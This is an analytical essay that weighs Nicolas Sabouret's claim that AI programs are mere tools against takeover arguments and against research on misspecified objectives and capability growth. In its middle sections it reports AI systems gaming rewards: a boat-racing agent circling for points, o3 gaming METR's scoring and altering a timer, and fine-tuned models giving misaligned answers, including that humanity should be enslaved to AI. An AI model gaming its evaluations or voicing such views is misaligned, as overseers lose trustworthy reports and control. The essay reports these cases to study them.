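# Nicolas Sabouret's arguments against fears of AI taking over humanity

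## Who Nicolas Sabouret is and what he argues

Nicolas Sabouret is a professor of computer science at Université Paris-Saclay and the author of popular books about artificial intelligence (AI). He argues that people who fear machines enslaving or replacing humanity have misunderstood what a computer program is. In his view, a program does what people wrote it to do, and an AI program remains a tool however impressive its results.

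The fear Sabouret rejects has a serious academic version. Its proponents, among them the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, think people may build a superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest. They argue that if its goals differed from what people want, the result could be a takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. They consider this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction to this view that draws on Bostrom, quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that superintelligence "could spell the end of the human race".

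### Career

According to Université Paris-Saclay's 2021 profile, *Nicolas Sabouret*, he loved flying and was preparing for the national civil aviation examination when a class on types of programming languages led him to computing instead. He wrote his doctorate on multi-agent systems, in which many separate programs interact. He wanted to devise algorithms that could reason about code while it ran, so that a person could query a process and get an explanation of what it was doing. He became an associate professor at Université Pierre et Marie Curie in Paris in 2003 and a full professor in 2012, when he moved to what is now Paris-Saclay. By 2021 he also directed its graduate school of computer science, which covers 22 laboratories.

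From 2006 he worked on affective computing, which uses computers to simulate, interpret and reproduce emotions and social behaviour. From 2010 to 2013 he led a European project called TARDIS, which produced a platform for simulating interviews with a virtual character. With the electricity company EDF, his team simulated the daily activity of households to study their energy use. He has therefore spent much of his career making programs imitate human behaviour, which has probably made him less likely to mistake the imitation for the real thing. This speciality is different from training large neural networks or studying AI safety, which matters when assessing his views on how far AI can go.

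### The books and their purpose

His first popular book, *Comprendre l'intelligence artificielle*, came out in 2019. CRC Press published the English edition, *Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, in 2020. Sabouret meant it for "a non-specialist reader, adult or adolescent". Most of its seventeen chapters explain one method each, such as how a GPS finds a route, how a program chooses a chess move, how ants inspired a way of searching for short paths, or what a neural network is. The second French edition (Ellipses, 2025) went to press in October 2025 and adds generative AI, meaning programs such as ChatGPT that produce text or images on request.

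The other book is *L'intelligence artificielle n'est pas une question technologique* ("Artificial intelligence is not a technological question"), published in April 2023, which he wrote with Laurent Bibard, a philosopher who teaches management at the business school ESSEC. Their collaboration began at a public event at ESSEC, where Sabouret heard Bibard speak about what characterises human beings. Sabouret told the computer scientist Bruno Mermet, in a 2024 review and interview with the same title as the book, that Bibard put simply some ideas he himself had struggled to express to people who confuse human and artificial intelligence. The two met for coffee every month or two until Bibard suggested recording their conversations.

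Bibard wanted to avoid the term "artificial intelligence" altogether, but Sabouret thinks he changed Bibard's mind by explaining its history. Even so, Sabouret told Mermet he often says in his talks that there is no intelligence in artificial intelligence, no learning in machine learning and no neurons in neural networks. ESSEC Metalab's *L'intelligence artificielle n'est pas une question technologique* (2023), which announced a discussion with both men, similarly summarizes the book as arguing that "there is no problem of artificial intelligence", only a problem of what people expect from things they have made. Sabouret's *What Artificial Intelligence Can Do and What It Cannot Do* (2022), a chapter for a more academic audience, argues that computational methods have limits, that overcoming them takes a great deal of human expertise, and that AI systems are therefore "largely made of human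 intelligence".

Sabouret told Université Paris-Saclay in 2021 that explaining exactly what AI can do would "remove the mystery from this field and settle the debate". In the introduction to the 2025 edition, he complains of thunderous announcements every week and says that calming the debate is as urgent as ever. His most direct statement about takeover is also in that introduction, where he writes that AI does not resemble human intelligence at all and has no secret plan to enslave humanity. He describes AI as a powerful force for changing the world, but still a tool that people must learn to master and whose misuse they must guard against.

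In the same introduction, Sabouret compares today's mixture of fear and excitement about AI to the reception of the first weaving looms in the Renaissance. (Hand looms are far older, so he presumably means mechanised ones.) These machines did work that only people had been able to do until then. Some spoke of a "machine of the devil", while others imagined that clothes would make themselves and nobody would have to work again. He concludes that the truth turned out to lie somewhere in between.

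The comparison with looms is a reasonable warning that people have overestimated new machines before, both as threats and as blessings, but it is weaker evidence about the machines themselves. Sabouret cites no records of how people received the looms; he writes that our ancestors "certainly" reacted this way. The worry he describes is also mainly about being supplanted at work. Nobody's case for AI takeover depends on AI being like a loom, so the loom's harmlessness in that respect does not refute any such case.

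His other favourite comparison has a similar gap. When AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, many people were shaken. Sabouret asks why, since nobody is surprised when a car beats Usain Bolt over 100 metres. (In the 2021 portrait, he used Carl Lewis and a Renault 4.) The comparison works well for a machine that beats people at one thing, but it applies to AI in general only if AI systems remain limited to single tasks.

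### The argument in premises

Sabouret makes his case in remarks spread over several books and interviews. The numbering here is a reconstruction, not his own:

1. A program does only what people wrote it to do.
2. Each program is specific to its problem, and neither general nor superhuman intelligence is in sight.
3. A machine is a tool without a will, so any danger comes from the people who use it.

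Therefore, AI takeover is not a realistic fear.

The first premise comes from the opening chapter of *Comprendre l'intelligence artificielle*. Sabouret suggests that we should ask what AI consists of before debating whether machines could enslave people and raise them like cattle. In the English text on Perlego, *Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, he writes of computers, "They simply do what we ask of them, nothing more." To explain why, he starts with the algorithm, a precise step-by-step method for processing information, which he compares to an omelette recipe. A program is an algorithm written in a language that a machine can interpret, and AI consists of writing programs for tasks that people do by using their intelligence. This is why he wants us to say "an AI program" and not "an AI". He writes that any intelligence involved belongs to the programmer.

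He extends this to machine learning, where a program's behaviour comes from automatic adjustment to data or rewards, without anyone writing each rule by hand. Sabouret sees this as one program writing another, under instructions that a person supplied. Many people who worry about an AI takeover describe the same process very differently. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview with Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares, discusses the idea that AI systems are "grown" rather than "crafted".

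The key term in the second premise is general AI, meaning AI that can handle very diverse tasks rather than one task or a narrow family of them. In June 2023, Sabouret told the interviewer in Altissia's *Nicolas Sabouret* (2023) that "today's AI programs" are not capable of it. In the 2025 edition, he still maintains that every problem needs its own program and suitable data, and that we are not about to see a computer write, by itself, a program for a problem it was not designed to solve. The part of the premise about superhuman intelligence is mostly inferred from this. Sabouret grants that machines outperform people at particular tasks, such as sudoku. But if AlphaGo cannot play chess until programmers rework it, a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything must be a long way off.

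Strong AI, which is easily confused with general AI, is AI that has a mind or understanding of its own rather than only behaving as if it did. The philosopher John Searle introduced the term, and *Philosophy of AI*, a survey from Cambridge University Press, gives his formula that the suitably programmed computer "really is a mind". When Sabouret told Altissia that "machines calculate – they do not 'think'", he was denying strong AI. That does not rule out general AI or superintelligence, because both terms are about what a system can do and neither requires it to be conscious. Someone could agree with Sabouret that machines have no mind and still expect them to outperform people at tasks of every kind. To rule that out, he needs the separate claim that programs stay specialised.

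Sabouret states the third premise most clearly in the same interview. Asked whether people should fear AI, he answered that "it's just a tool and a tool is neither good nor bad". He compared it to nuclear physics, where society must regulate the misuse and not the science. He also objected to the question's wording, because he thought that speaking of "artificial intelligence" as something to be feared encourages a habit of treating these tools as people. He thought "AI systems" would be a better name. He did say that people should fear and prevent misuse, and he also worried about the energy and natural resources that some methods consume, deep learning in particular.

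Sabouret presents two of his premises, that programs follow instructions and that machines are tools, as truths about all computers that no new product could overturn. His third premise, that general AI is not in sight, describes the state of the technology and can go out of date. If it does, the first two would have to support his conclusion on their own, for machines far more capable than the ones he had in mind.

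Sabouret writes that AI has no secret plan to enslave humanity, and most readers will take him to mean that takeover is nothing to worry about. That conclusion goes further than his words. Bostrom and Yudkowsky do not think that present AI systems are hiding such a plan. Their argument depends only on a very capable system pursuing a goal that its makers did not quite intend.

### How much he has written on the question

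Sabouret writes little about AI takeover. He mentions the secret plan in part of one sentence in a short introduction, and the human cattle in part of another at the start of the first chapter. He discusses whether to fear AI in a few paragraphs of an interview that is otherwise about definitions, skills and education. The English edition is about 160 pages long, with six pages for a chapter called "Strong AI" and four for "Is There Cause for Concern?", whose subtitle says that AI can be misused. In his first book, the long, careful passages explain how programs work. He wrote them to teach beginners, and they provide most of the support for the first two premises.

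Sabouret did not attempt a full rebuttal of Bostrom. The argument isn't his alone, since many people who know how computers work find something like it obvious.

No published critic appears to have answered Sabouret by name on AI takeover. The closest to a challenge came from Mermet, a sympathetic reviewer, who asked him what was wrong with a three-step argument that a computer could reproduce human intelligence because the brain is an electrochemical system. Sabouret disputed two of the steps, but the exchange was about whether machines can match the human mind and did not address takeover. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others have objected to the kind of argument Sabouret makes, but not in reply to him.

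## Does a program do only what it was designed to do?

Sabouret's first premise is that a program does only what people wrote it to do. In the 2025 Ellipses edition, he argues for this in stages, starting with school arithmetic and ending with machine learning.

### From addition to machine learning

To add 346 and 78, a child writes the digits in columns, adds the units, notes the carry and moves on to the tens. Anyone who follows this recipe gets 424, even without understanding why it works. An engineer can wire the recipe into a calculator. Sabouret credits the nineteenth-century inventor Charles Babbage with the idea behind the computer, which is to treat the recipe as information. A machine that can decode recipes written in symbols can add or multiply, depending on which recipe it receives.

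In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a very simple machine of this kind. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, such as 0 or 1, and a numbered list of instructions. In Sabouret's example, instruction 1267 covers two cases. If the current cell holds a 1, the machine writes a 0, moves one cell to the left and repeats instruction 1267. If the cell holds a 0, the machine moves one cell to the right and goes to instruction 3146. So if the machine starts at the right-hand end of a row of 1s, it changes them to 0s one by one until it reaches a 0, and then goes on to instruction 3146. Turing proved that such machines can carry out any algorithm. Sabouret explains that a computer works in the same way, with its memory in place of the tape.

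Sabouret compares this to a gamebook, a story that tells you, for example, to note that you have picked up a sword and turn to page 37. A reader chooses whether to open the chest or enter the dragon's lair, but the machine does only what the author wrote and, in Sabouret's words, "makes no decision".

Sabouret insists that a program follows its author's instructions even in machine learning, where one program writes another from data. This is possible because a program is itself information, which another program can create or change. In the gamebook analogy, the author tells the reader to replace certain words on the page or to write new instructions on the blank pages at the back, and the reader is still following the author's instructions. Likewise, a program can produce only the kind of program that its own instructions lead to. Google's engineers spent years building AlphaGo this way.

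This correctly describes how computers work, but the gamebook has changed along the way. At first, the author wrote everything the machine followed. By the end, some pages hold text that the author didn't write and may never have read. The author chose the rule for filling those pages, but their content also depends on the data. In a large neural network, the new pages are billions of numbers, which the training program adjusts a little at a time to improve the score of the network's results. Engineers can inspect all of these numbers and still not know how the network will behave in a new situation.

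### Three things the premise could mean

When someone says that a program does what people designed it to do, they might mean any of these:

- The program executes its instructions.
- The program behaves as its designers foresaw.
- The program does what its designers wanted.

All three are true of the addition program, so there is no need to separate them. Sabouret's argument establishes that programs execute their instructions, which is true of every program, including viruses and programs that miscalculate salaries. It would also be true of a program that took over the world, if such a program could exist, so it is not a reason to think that none will.

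The premise is reassuring only if it means that designers foresee what their programs will do, or at least that the programs end up doing what designers want. Neither follows from the way a Turing machine works. Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol. So someone can know all of a program's instructions and still not know what it will do.

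### Lovelace and Turing

Sabouret's premise is older than the electronic computer. In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Babbage, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing (1950) quoted these words in his paper on whether machines can think and replied to them in several ways.

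Alan Turing said that machines often surprised him. He admitted that this was largely because he calculated hastily and made careless assumptions. But he thought that people who deny that machines can surprise us wrongly assume, as philosophers and mathematicians often do, that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. He also distinguished "errors of functioning", where a fault makes the machine depart from its design, from "errors of conclusion", where a machine without faults produces a false statement. A machine that draws general conclusions from examples must sometimes make errors of conclusion, even when it works as designed.

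Turing's most relevant reply concerns learning. He proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, partly with rewards that make the behaviour leading up to them more likely to recur. He anticipated something like Sabouret's point about obedience, the objection that a machine's rules cannot change if they already describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it. He agreed that the basic rules never change, and said that learning alters only lesser, temporary ones. But he added that the teacher "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", even if the teacher can still predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. He therefore found it strange to say that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do.

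### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, worried about what machines might do. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, which is sceptical of his warnings, quotes an article he drafted for the *New York Times* in 1949. He predicted there that machines would do what we actually ask "and not what we ought to ask them to do". Sabouret makes almost the same claim, that computers do what we ask and nothing more, but he finds it comforting, while Wiener found it alarming.

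In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the claim that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it, and the conclusion often drawn from it, that a machine must always remain under its maker's control. His main example was a checkers program that adjusted the weight it gave to features of the board according to which games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such programs could beat the people who had written them. Wiener accepted that people might eventually be able to understand any machine, but he noted that this could happen long after the machine had finished its task.

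Wiener's other examples involve a misspecified objective, meaning a goal or reward that differs from what the designers wanted. A bottle factory that runs for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles. A machine trained on war games could win on points while sacrificing everything its country cares about, if the rules for victory did not match what the country wanted. He wrote that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

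Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote the rebuttal. He had written the best-known learning program for checkers, very probably the one Wiener had in mind. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that a program could learn to play better than its author in 8 or 10 hours of machine time. It was given the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter, but not how much each one counted or whether it was good or bad. Samuel still thought Wiener was wrong, and *Science* published his reply in September 1960. In its central passage, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote, "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", and said that it has no will. He argued that, apart from occasional malfunctions, only what people put into a machine comes out. In his view, any intentions it seems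 to have are those of its programmer, or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by following the programmer's rules.

This is very close to Sabouret's position, and Samuel had some reason to be satisfied with it. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) looked back on the dispute after Wiener's death and called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". Samuel was right about computers up to then. He was also right that a program that beats its author at checkers is nothing to fear, since its author built it to win. Samuel hadn't foreseen his program's individual moves, but he did want the result.

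Samuel's reply does not rebut the bottle factory example, though. The factory needs no magic or will of its own, and nothing comes out of it that somebody did not put in. It bankrupts its owner because somebody put in the wrong goal. Samuel also concedes more than he seems to about "subsidiary" intentions, because a programmer who specifies a goal may not have thought of every intermediate step that a machine could derive from it.

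### The boat that did not finish the race

The standard real example of a misspecified objective involves a program much simpler than current systems. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes this program, or "agent", which learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries out actions and the training program makes the ones that earn more reward more likely. People play the game to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the goal of finishing.

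The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. But its score, the measure it was trained on, was on average 20% higher than that of human players. OpenAI found that this was also higher than any score possible by completing the course normally.

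The computer did not malfunction, and the training program raised the score, as its designers had told it to. But they had not foreseen the result and did not want it. It would be odd to reassure them by saying that the program had done only what they told it to do.

This sort of mistake has a partial remedy, which shows how precise the instructions have to be. DeepMind (2020) uses the same boat to explain that extra rewards for steps along the way can change which strategy is best, unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, this means choosing a measure of progress, Φ, and making each extra reward equal to Φ after the move minus Φ before it. A boat that goes in a circle ends with the Φ it started with, so (ignoring any discount for later rewards) its gains and losses add up to zero, and circling the lagoon would have earned the agent nothing. But somebody still has to choose a final goal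 that captures what people want, and DeepMind notes that this can be difficult too.

### Evidence from language models

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, show the same pattern as the boat in the video game. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that some models gamed the scoring of its tests. Longterm Wiki's *Reward Hacking* gives the rate as 1–2% of task attempts for OpenAI's o3 model, and 43 times higher when the scoring function was visible. It also mentions o3 altering the timer in an evaluation. These figures come from a machine-written summary of METR's work, so they may be only rough. *Your AIs don't do what you want*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a later security test in which two OpenAI models tried to get the stored answers instead of solving the problems.

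Betley, Warncke, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues first reported a stranger result in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned finished models, meaning that they trained them further on a narrow set of examples, in which an assistant supplied computer code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's Japanese press summary (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before this training and did so more than 80% of the time afterwards, as the researchers intended. But they also asked a set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave no misaligned answers, meaning harmful ones at odds with what its makers intended. The fine-tuned model gave them about 20% of the time, including violent advice and, when asked for philosophical thoughts, the opinion that humanity should be enslaved to AI.

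This last answer is the fantasy that Sabouret makes fun of. It matters here because nobody had put that opinion into the training examples, which were about code. It isn't evidence of a secret plan, since a language model can produce such a sentence without pursuing any goal.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that the effect did not arise when the original researchers trained models on secure code, or on insecure code that they presented as educational. So both the flaws in the code and its apparent purpose mattered. This suggests that the models learned something more general than a way of programming, perhaps the habits of an assistant that harms its users. Nature Asia (2026) reports that it remains unclear how the behaviour spreads between tasks.

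Later research has made the effect harder to attribute to one odd dataset. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists studies that reproduced it with bad medical advice and with examples of score gaming, and in several types of model. It also cites work that traces the effect to internal features corresponding to a persona, and that finds it easier for a model to adopt a broadly bad persona than to learn to behave badly only on the task in question. However, it cites Minder and colleagues (2026), who argue that training on narrow data alone does not realistically represent a model's full training, and who recommend mixing in harmless data. Their argument is a good reason not to treat the 20% as an estimate for ordinary chatbots. It is a weaker objection to using the experiment against Sabouret's premise, because one clear case is enough to show that a training program can produce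 behaviour its designers did not ask for.

### Is it all human error?

Sabouret could accept nearly all of this evidence. He already explains in his book that a learning program produces a good program only if people give it good data and good instructions, and that "none of this works by itself". If the gamebook's author tells the reader to replace every "e" with a "w", the adventure will soon be over, and the author is at fault. In the 2023 interview with Altissia, he similarly said that AI results come from a calculation "programmed with a specific goal" and that AI always requires human expertise. On this view, OpenAI chose the wrong score for its boat, Betley's team deliberately trained on bad examples, and the answer to both problems is better engineering.

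I think this is his best reply, and the evidence supports part of it. OpenAI thought a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from going in circles. It also suggested having the agent imitate human players or infer the goal of a race from many similar games, though it warned that these methods could have flaws too. Models trained on secure code did not go wrong. Longterm Wiki reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used "inoculation prompting" to reduce misalignment resulting from score gaming by 75–90%. This involves telling the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable in that setting.

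However, the reply removes the reassurance that the premise seemed to offer. If bad instructions can produce bad programs, a program can follow its instructions perfectly and still do something nobody wanted. Our safety then depends on engineers' skill in noticing and correcting their mistakes in time. They may well manage it, but we can't infer this from facts about Turing machines.

Sabouret also has in mind mistakes that break a program. He writes that a program given the wrong instructions will probably contain errors and be incapable of any "intelligent" processing. A gamebook full of "w"s is useless, and its author will notice at once. But other mistakes leave a program capable. The boat was very good at scoring points but not at racing, and anyone who looked only at its scores would have thought the training a success. Wiener's war machine would also have looked excellent until it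 was used in a war. Errors of this kind are harder to notice than errors that break a program, and they matter more the more the program can do.

Engineers also cannot always recognise bad data beforehand. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* mentions an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained models on outdated bird taxonomy, which is harmless by any ordinary standard, and the identity the models seemed to adopt changed unexpectedly. If "good data" means only data that turns out to produce a good program, the advice to use good data is correct but does not help an engineer choose it.

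Wiener agreed with Sabouret that people are responsible for these failures. Asked in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers might one day get the upper hand over people, he said there was definitely a danger if people were not realistic, and that it was "essentially intellectual laziness". But he did not think people could always correct their mistakes. OpenAI's researchers could change the reward after watching their boat burn, whereas Wiener was worried about machines that act so quickly and irrevocably that nobody gets the chance to correct them.

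## Is general or superhuman AI out of reach?

A misspecified objective did little harm in the boat-racing program because the program could only race boats. Sabouret's second premise implies that AI programs will remain confined to their own problems for a long time. He gives several reasons, some about the programs that existed when he wrote and others about the limits of computation.

### One program for each problem

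Sabouret's main example is AlphaGo. In the 2025 edition he explains that Google's engineers wrote a first program, which studied games of Go and produced a second program that picks the best move in each position. The second program is useless for any other game. Sabouret asks whether anyone expects a racing car to beat eggs and do the laundry. Computer scientists could adapt the first program to chess, but they would have to modify it, describe the rules of chess and explain how to analyse a chessboard. He thinks adapting the program is too difficult for a computer to do by itself, because there are too many kinds of data and too many rules.

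AlphaGo was already a poor example when his first book came out in 2019. In December 2017, DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which used a single learning method for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. AlphaZero received only the rules and played against itself, starting with random moves. After about four hours of training, it had overtaken Stockfish, then the leading chess program. MuZero followed in 2019 and did not need the rules. It learned to predict the consequences of its moves, matched AlphaZero at all three board games, and learned 57 Atari video games.

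Sabouret's claim holds for these programs in a narrow sense. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the one that played chess could not play Go, and people still had to connect the program to each game and supply the result. But he had argued that computer scientists would have to rework the program for a new game, and by 2019 computing time had replaced most of that work.

Language models made even separate training for each task unnecessary. In the introduction to his 2025 edition, Sabouret describes ChatGPT as able to answer any question faster than a human and to talk about any subject in any language. This is hard to reconcile with his claim in the first chapter that every problem needs its own program and suitable data. He could reply that ChatGPT has only one task, predicting text. That is roughly right, but a program with that one task can translate, write job applications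 and write other programs, so calling it "specific" no longer tells us much about what it can't do.

In *IA, quo vadis ?*, a chapter on the future of AI, Daniel Andler and Mehdi Khamassi (2025) describe how researchers came to write one program per task. Early researchers wanted a machine that could solve problems of almost any kind, and Herbert Simon and Allen Newell called theirs the General Problem Solver. When this proved too hard, most researchers settled for building a separate program for each task, which produced many useful systems. Around the end of the twentieth century, a few revived the older ambition, and ChatGPT made it look achievable. If this history is right, Sabouret has mistaken a successful research strategy, writing one program per task, for a limit on what a program can do.

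### Calculating, thinking and making sandwiches

The interviewer for Altissia asked Sabouret about a claim by Luc Julia, a co-creator of the voice assistant Siri, that how algorithms perform has nothing to do with intelligence. Sabouret answered that machines calculate and do not think. He also quoted Julia's remark that intelligence "isn't only winning at Go, it's also knowing how to make a sandwich", and called it absolutely true.

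The sandwich remark is about breadth, and it is a fair test of general AI. General AI and superintelligence are both defined by performance, so whether machines think is a separate question. Sabouret's own account of AI allows for machines that outperform us without thinking. He adopts a definition by Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, in which AI programs take on tasks that people "for now" do better, and he adds that the programs need not do them as humans would.

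His comparison of AlphaGo with a car that outruns Usain Bolt has the same implication, because the car wins even though it does not run. Sabouret writes that AlphaGo surpassed people at strategic thinking, which he calls their favourite ground, and that it played a move no human had anticipated. So he accepts that a machine can outperform people at something we regard as thinking, even if the machine does not think. His doubts are about how many tasks superhuman performance could extend to, not whether it is possible in principle.

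### More chess games than atoms

Bibard told Mermet that he loves how clearly Sabouret explains that there are more possible games of chess than atoms in the visible universe. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that a move by White and a reply by Black offer about 10³ possibilities, and that a typical game lasts 40 such pairs of moves, which gives (10³)⁴⁰ = 10¹²⁰ games. Physicists put the number of atoms in the visible universe at roughly 10⁸⁰. A computer that stored one game in every atom could therefore hold only about one in 10⁴⁰ of the possible games.

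Sabouret uses this comparison to explain why AI works by approximation, and he is right. According to Mermet, his book with Bibard also explains the limits of AI using results on complexity (how much time and memory a problem requires) and undecidability (some problems cannot be solved in every case by any algorithm). These results are also sound, but they apply equally to people. Nobody has examined 10¹²⁰ games, and to win, a chess player needs only to approximate better than the opponent.

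Programs now play chess far better than any human. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 is the highest any person has achieved, while the best chess programs are rated around 3600 on their own lists. In the Elo system, a player rated *d* points below an opponent scores an average of 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) points per game. With a gap of 700 points, that is less than two points in a hundred games. The two lists come from different pools of players, so the real gap is uncertain, but nobody doubts that the programs would win. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength while examining only about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish, because its network was better at picking out the moves worth considering.

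In the Altissia interview, Sabouret says that because many problems have no exact answer that a machine could reach, researchers have developed many AI techniques, each adapted to a particular set of problems. He could have cited a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, which shows that no search method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. But most of those problems have no structure, unlike the ones people care about. The theorem also applies to humans, and one person can still learn chess, law and cookery, so it doesn't rule out general AI.

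Intractability does limit what a superintelligence could do. It could not play perfect chess or predict some things in detail, such as the weather a year ahead. But it might still be much better than us at everything we do.

### Mermet's argument about the brain

Mermet's challenge to the two authors appeared in the November 2024 issue of the French computing society's bulletin. Their book explains that a machine cannot reproduce human intelligence, and he asked them to find the flaw in this argument:

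1. Human intelligence is a matter of how the brain works.
2. The brain is a set of connected neurons, whose working consists of electrochemical processes.
3. A computer can reproduce any electrochemical process.

Therefore, a computer can reproduce human intelligence.

Sabouret saw two flaws. He thought the first step was too simple, because our emotions and our whole body contribute to our intelligence, but he was willing to accept it if "the brain" meant the centre of the nervous system, where the emotions end up. He objected mainly to the third step. Every operation in a simulation takes time, and reproducing all these processes would take an astronomical amount of computing time, which we do not have.

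Bibard rejected the first step. He recalled a student in a professional training course who began a sentence with "My brain…". He jokingly interrupted her to say he would run away if he saw thirty brains on the tables in front of him. He said that he teaches people, and that nobody has seen a human brain work outside a body.

Sabouret's main objection is about cost, so it leaves Mermet's conclusion intact as a claim about what is possible in principle. The cost also depends enormously on how much detail the simulation needs. In their 2008 report *Whole Brain Emulation*, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that a fairly simple model of every neuron in a brain would need around 10¹⁸ operations a second to run in real time, and that following individual molecules would need around 10⁴³. The fastest supercomputers have already passed the first figure. At the second, a machine of that speed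 would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ years to simulate one second of brain activity, more than 20 million times the age of the universe. Sabouret is therefore right if intelligence depends on individual molecules and probably wrong if it doesn't, and nobody yet knows which. (A simulation would also need a detailed map of a living brain, which nobody has.)

Bibard's point about the body is a good reason to doubt that a brain in isolation would think like a person, though a simulation could in principle include a body too. Neither man's answer counts against superintelligence. AlphaZero did not copy grandmasters' brains, and the builders of today's language models are not trying to simulate neurons in detail.

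### What AI systems can do in late 2026

Sabouret's claims about the state of the technology are now the most outdated part of his case. METR measures an AI system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the time horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A 50% success rate is well short of reliability, but tasks of that length would take a person several working days.

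OpenAI tracks how often its agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) complete real research work without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates this rate at 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The results varied greatly by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those involving complex code for running finished models.

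These results make Sabouret's claim that every problem needs its own program outdated. His claim that we won't soon see a computer write a program for a problem it was not designed to solve is also outdated, at least on any ordinary reading, since nobody designed OpenAI's models for one particular research task. Sabouret could reply that the computer doesn't do this "by itself", because a person still assigns the task, but the reason he gave was that writing such programs is too difficult.

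Sabouret told Altissia in 2023 that AI programs could not adapt to very diverse tasks. This is no longer true of work done on a computer, but none of these measurements cover kitchen tasks, so making Julia's sandwich remains a reasonable challenge.

Models are also weaker where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of METR's tests of judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics.

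In its September report, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI said people still set research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue and whether to deploy systems. This supports Sabouret's view that AI needs human expertise, but this division of labour could change. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

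In retrospect, Sabouret relied too much on what programs could do when he was writing. French campaigners similarly accused the Commission de l'intelligence artificielle of judging AI's risks only by past capabilities in its official report, though the report does have a chapter on whether to prepare for an AI smarter than us.

### A more careful scepticism

Other prominent researchers shared Sabouret's doubts. HEC Paris' *Are We All Wrong About AI?* describes a conference near Paris in February 2025, where the statistician Michael Jordan, the AI researcher Bernhard Schölkopf and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, all doubted that language models would lead to human-level AI. LeCun said that training on text alone would never achieve it, because a four-year-old has taken in more data through sight than the largest language model has through text. He also wanted researchers to abandon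 reinforcement learning, which has since driven much of AI's progress in mathematics and coding.

Andler and Khamassi, writing later that year, make a better case than Sabouret, partly because they say which kind of general AI they doubt. The weakest definition they consider requires a system to do any information task that is within human reach, can be set and answered in ordinary language, and has a result whose quality we can measure. A stronger definition requires it to do everything human intelligence can do, and the strongest requires it to *be* like human intelligence. Meeting the first definition doesn't guarantee meeting the others, and Andler in particular thinks that much of human intelligence consists in handling situations that do not come as well-defined problems.

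Some of their evidence is out of date. They mention a version of ChatGPT that was told five shirts take five hours to dry in the sun and wrongly answered that thirty would take thirty hours. Their deeper argument is that intelligence includes noticing new problems worth solving, which requires a kind of autonomy that AI systems lack. Robots can choose their own intermediate goals, they write, but people still choose the final ones. They also think AI will have to learn from acting in the physical world. METR's test fits their point about noticing problems well, because designing a useful evaluation means working out what is worth asking. But it is only one test, and models might improve at this as they have at other things.

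Andler and Khamassi expect that within years or decades we could face "very powerful" systems that surpass today's without ever resembling us, and whose correct answers we could not explain. They think we should prepare for this, but they consider the fear that such systems would be truly superhuman and would use their intelligence to subjugate or eradicate us exaggerated. So even these sceptics reject much of Sabouret's second premise. Their reassurance depends mostly on the claim that machines have no final goals of their own, which is closer to his third.

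### The intelligence explosion

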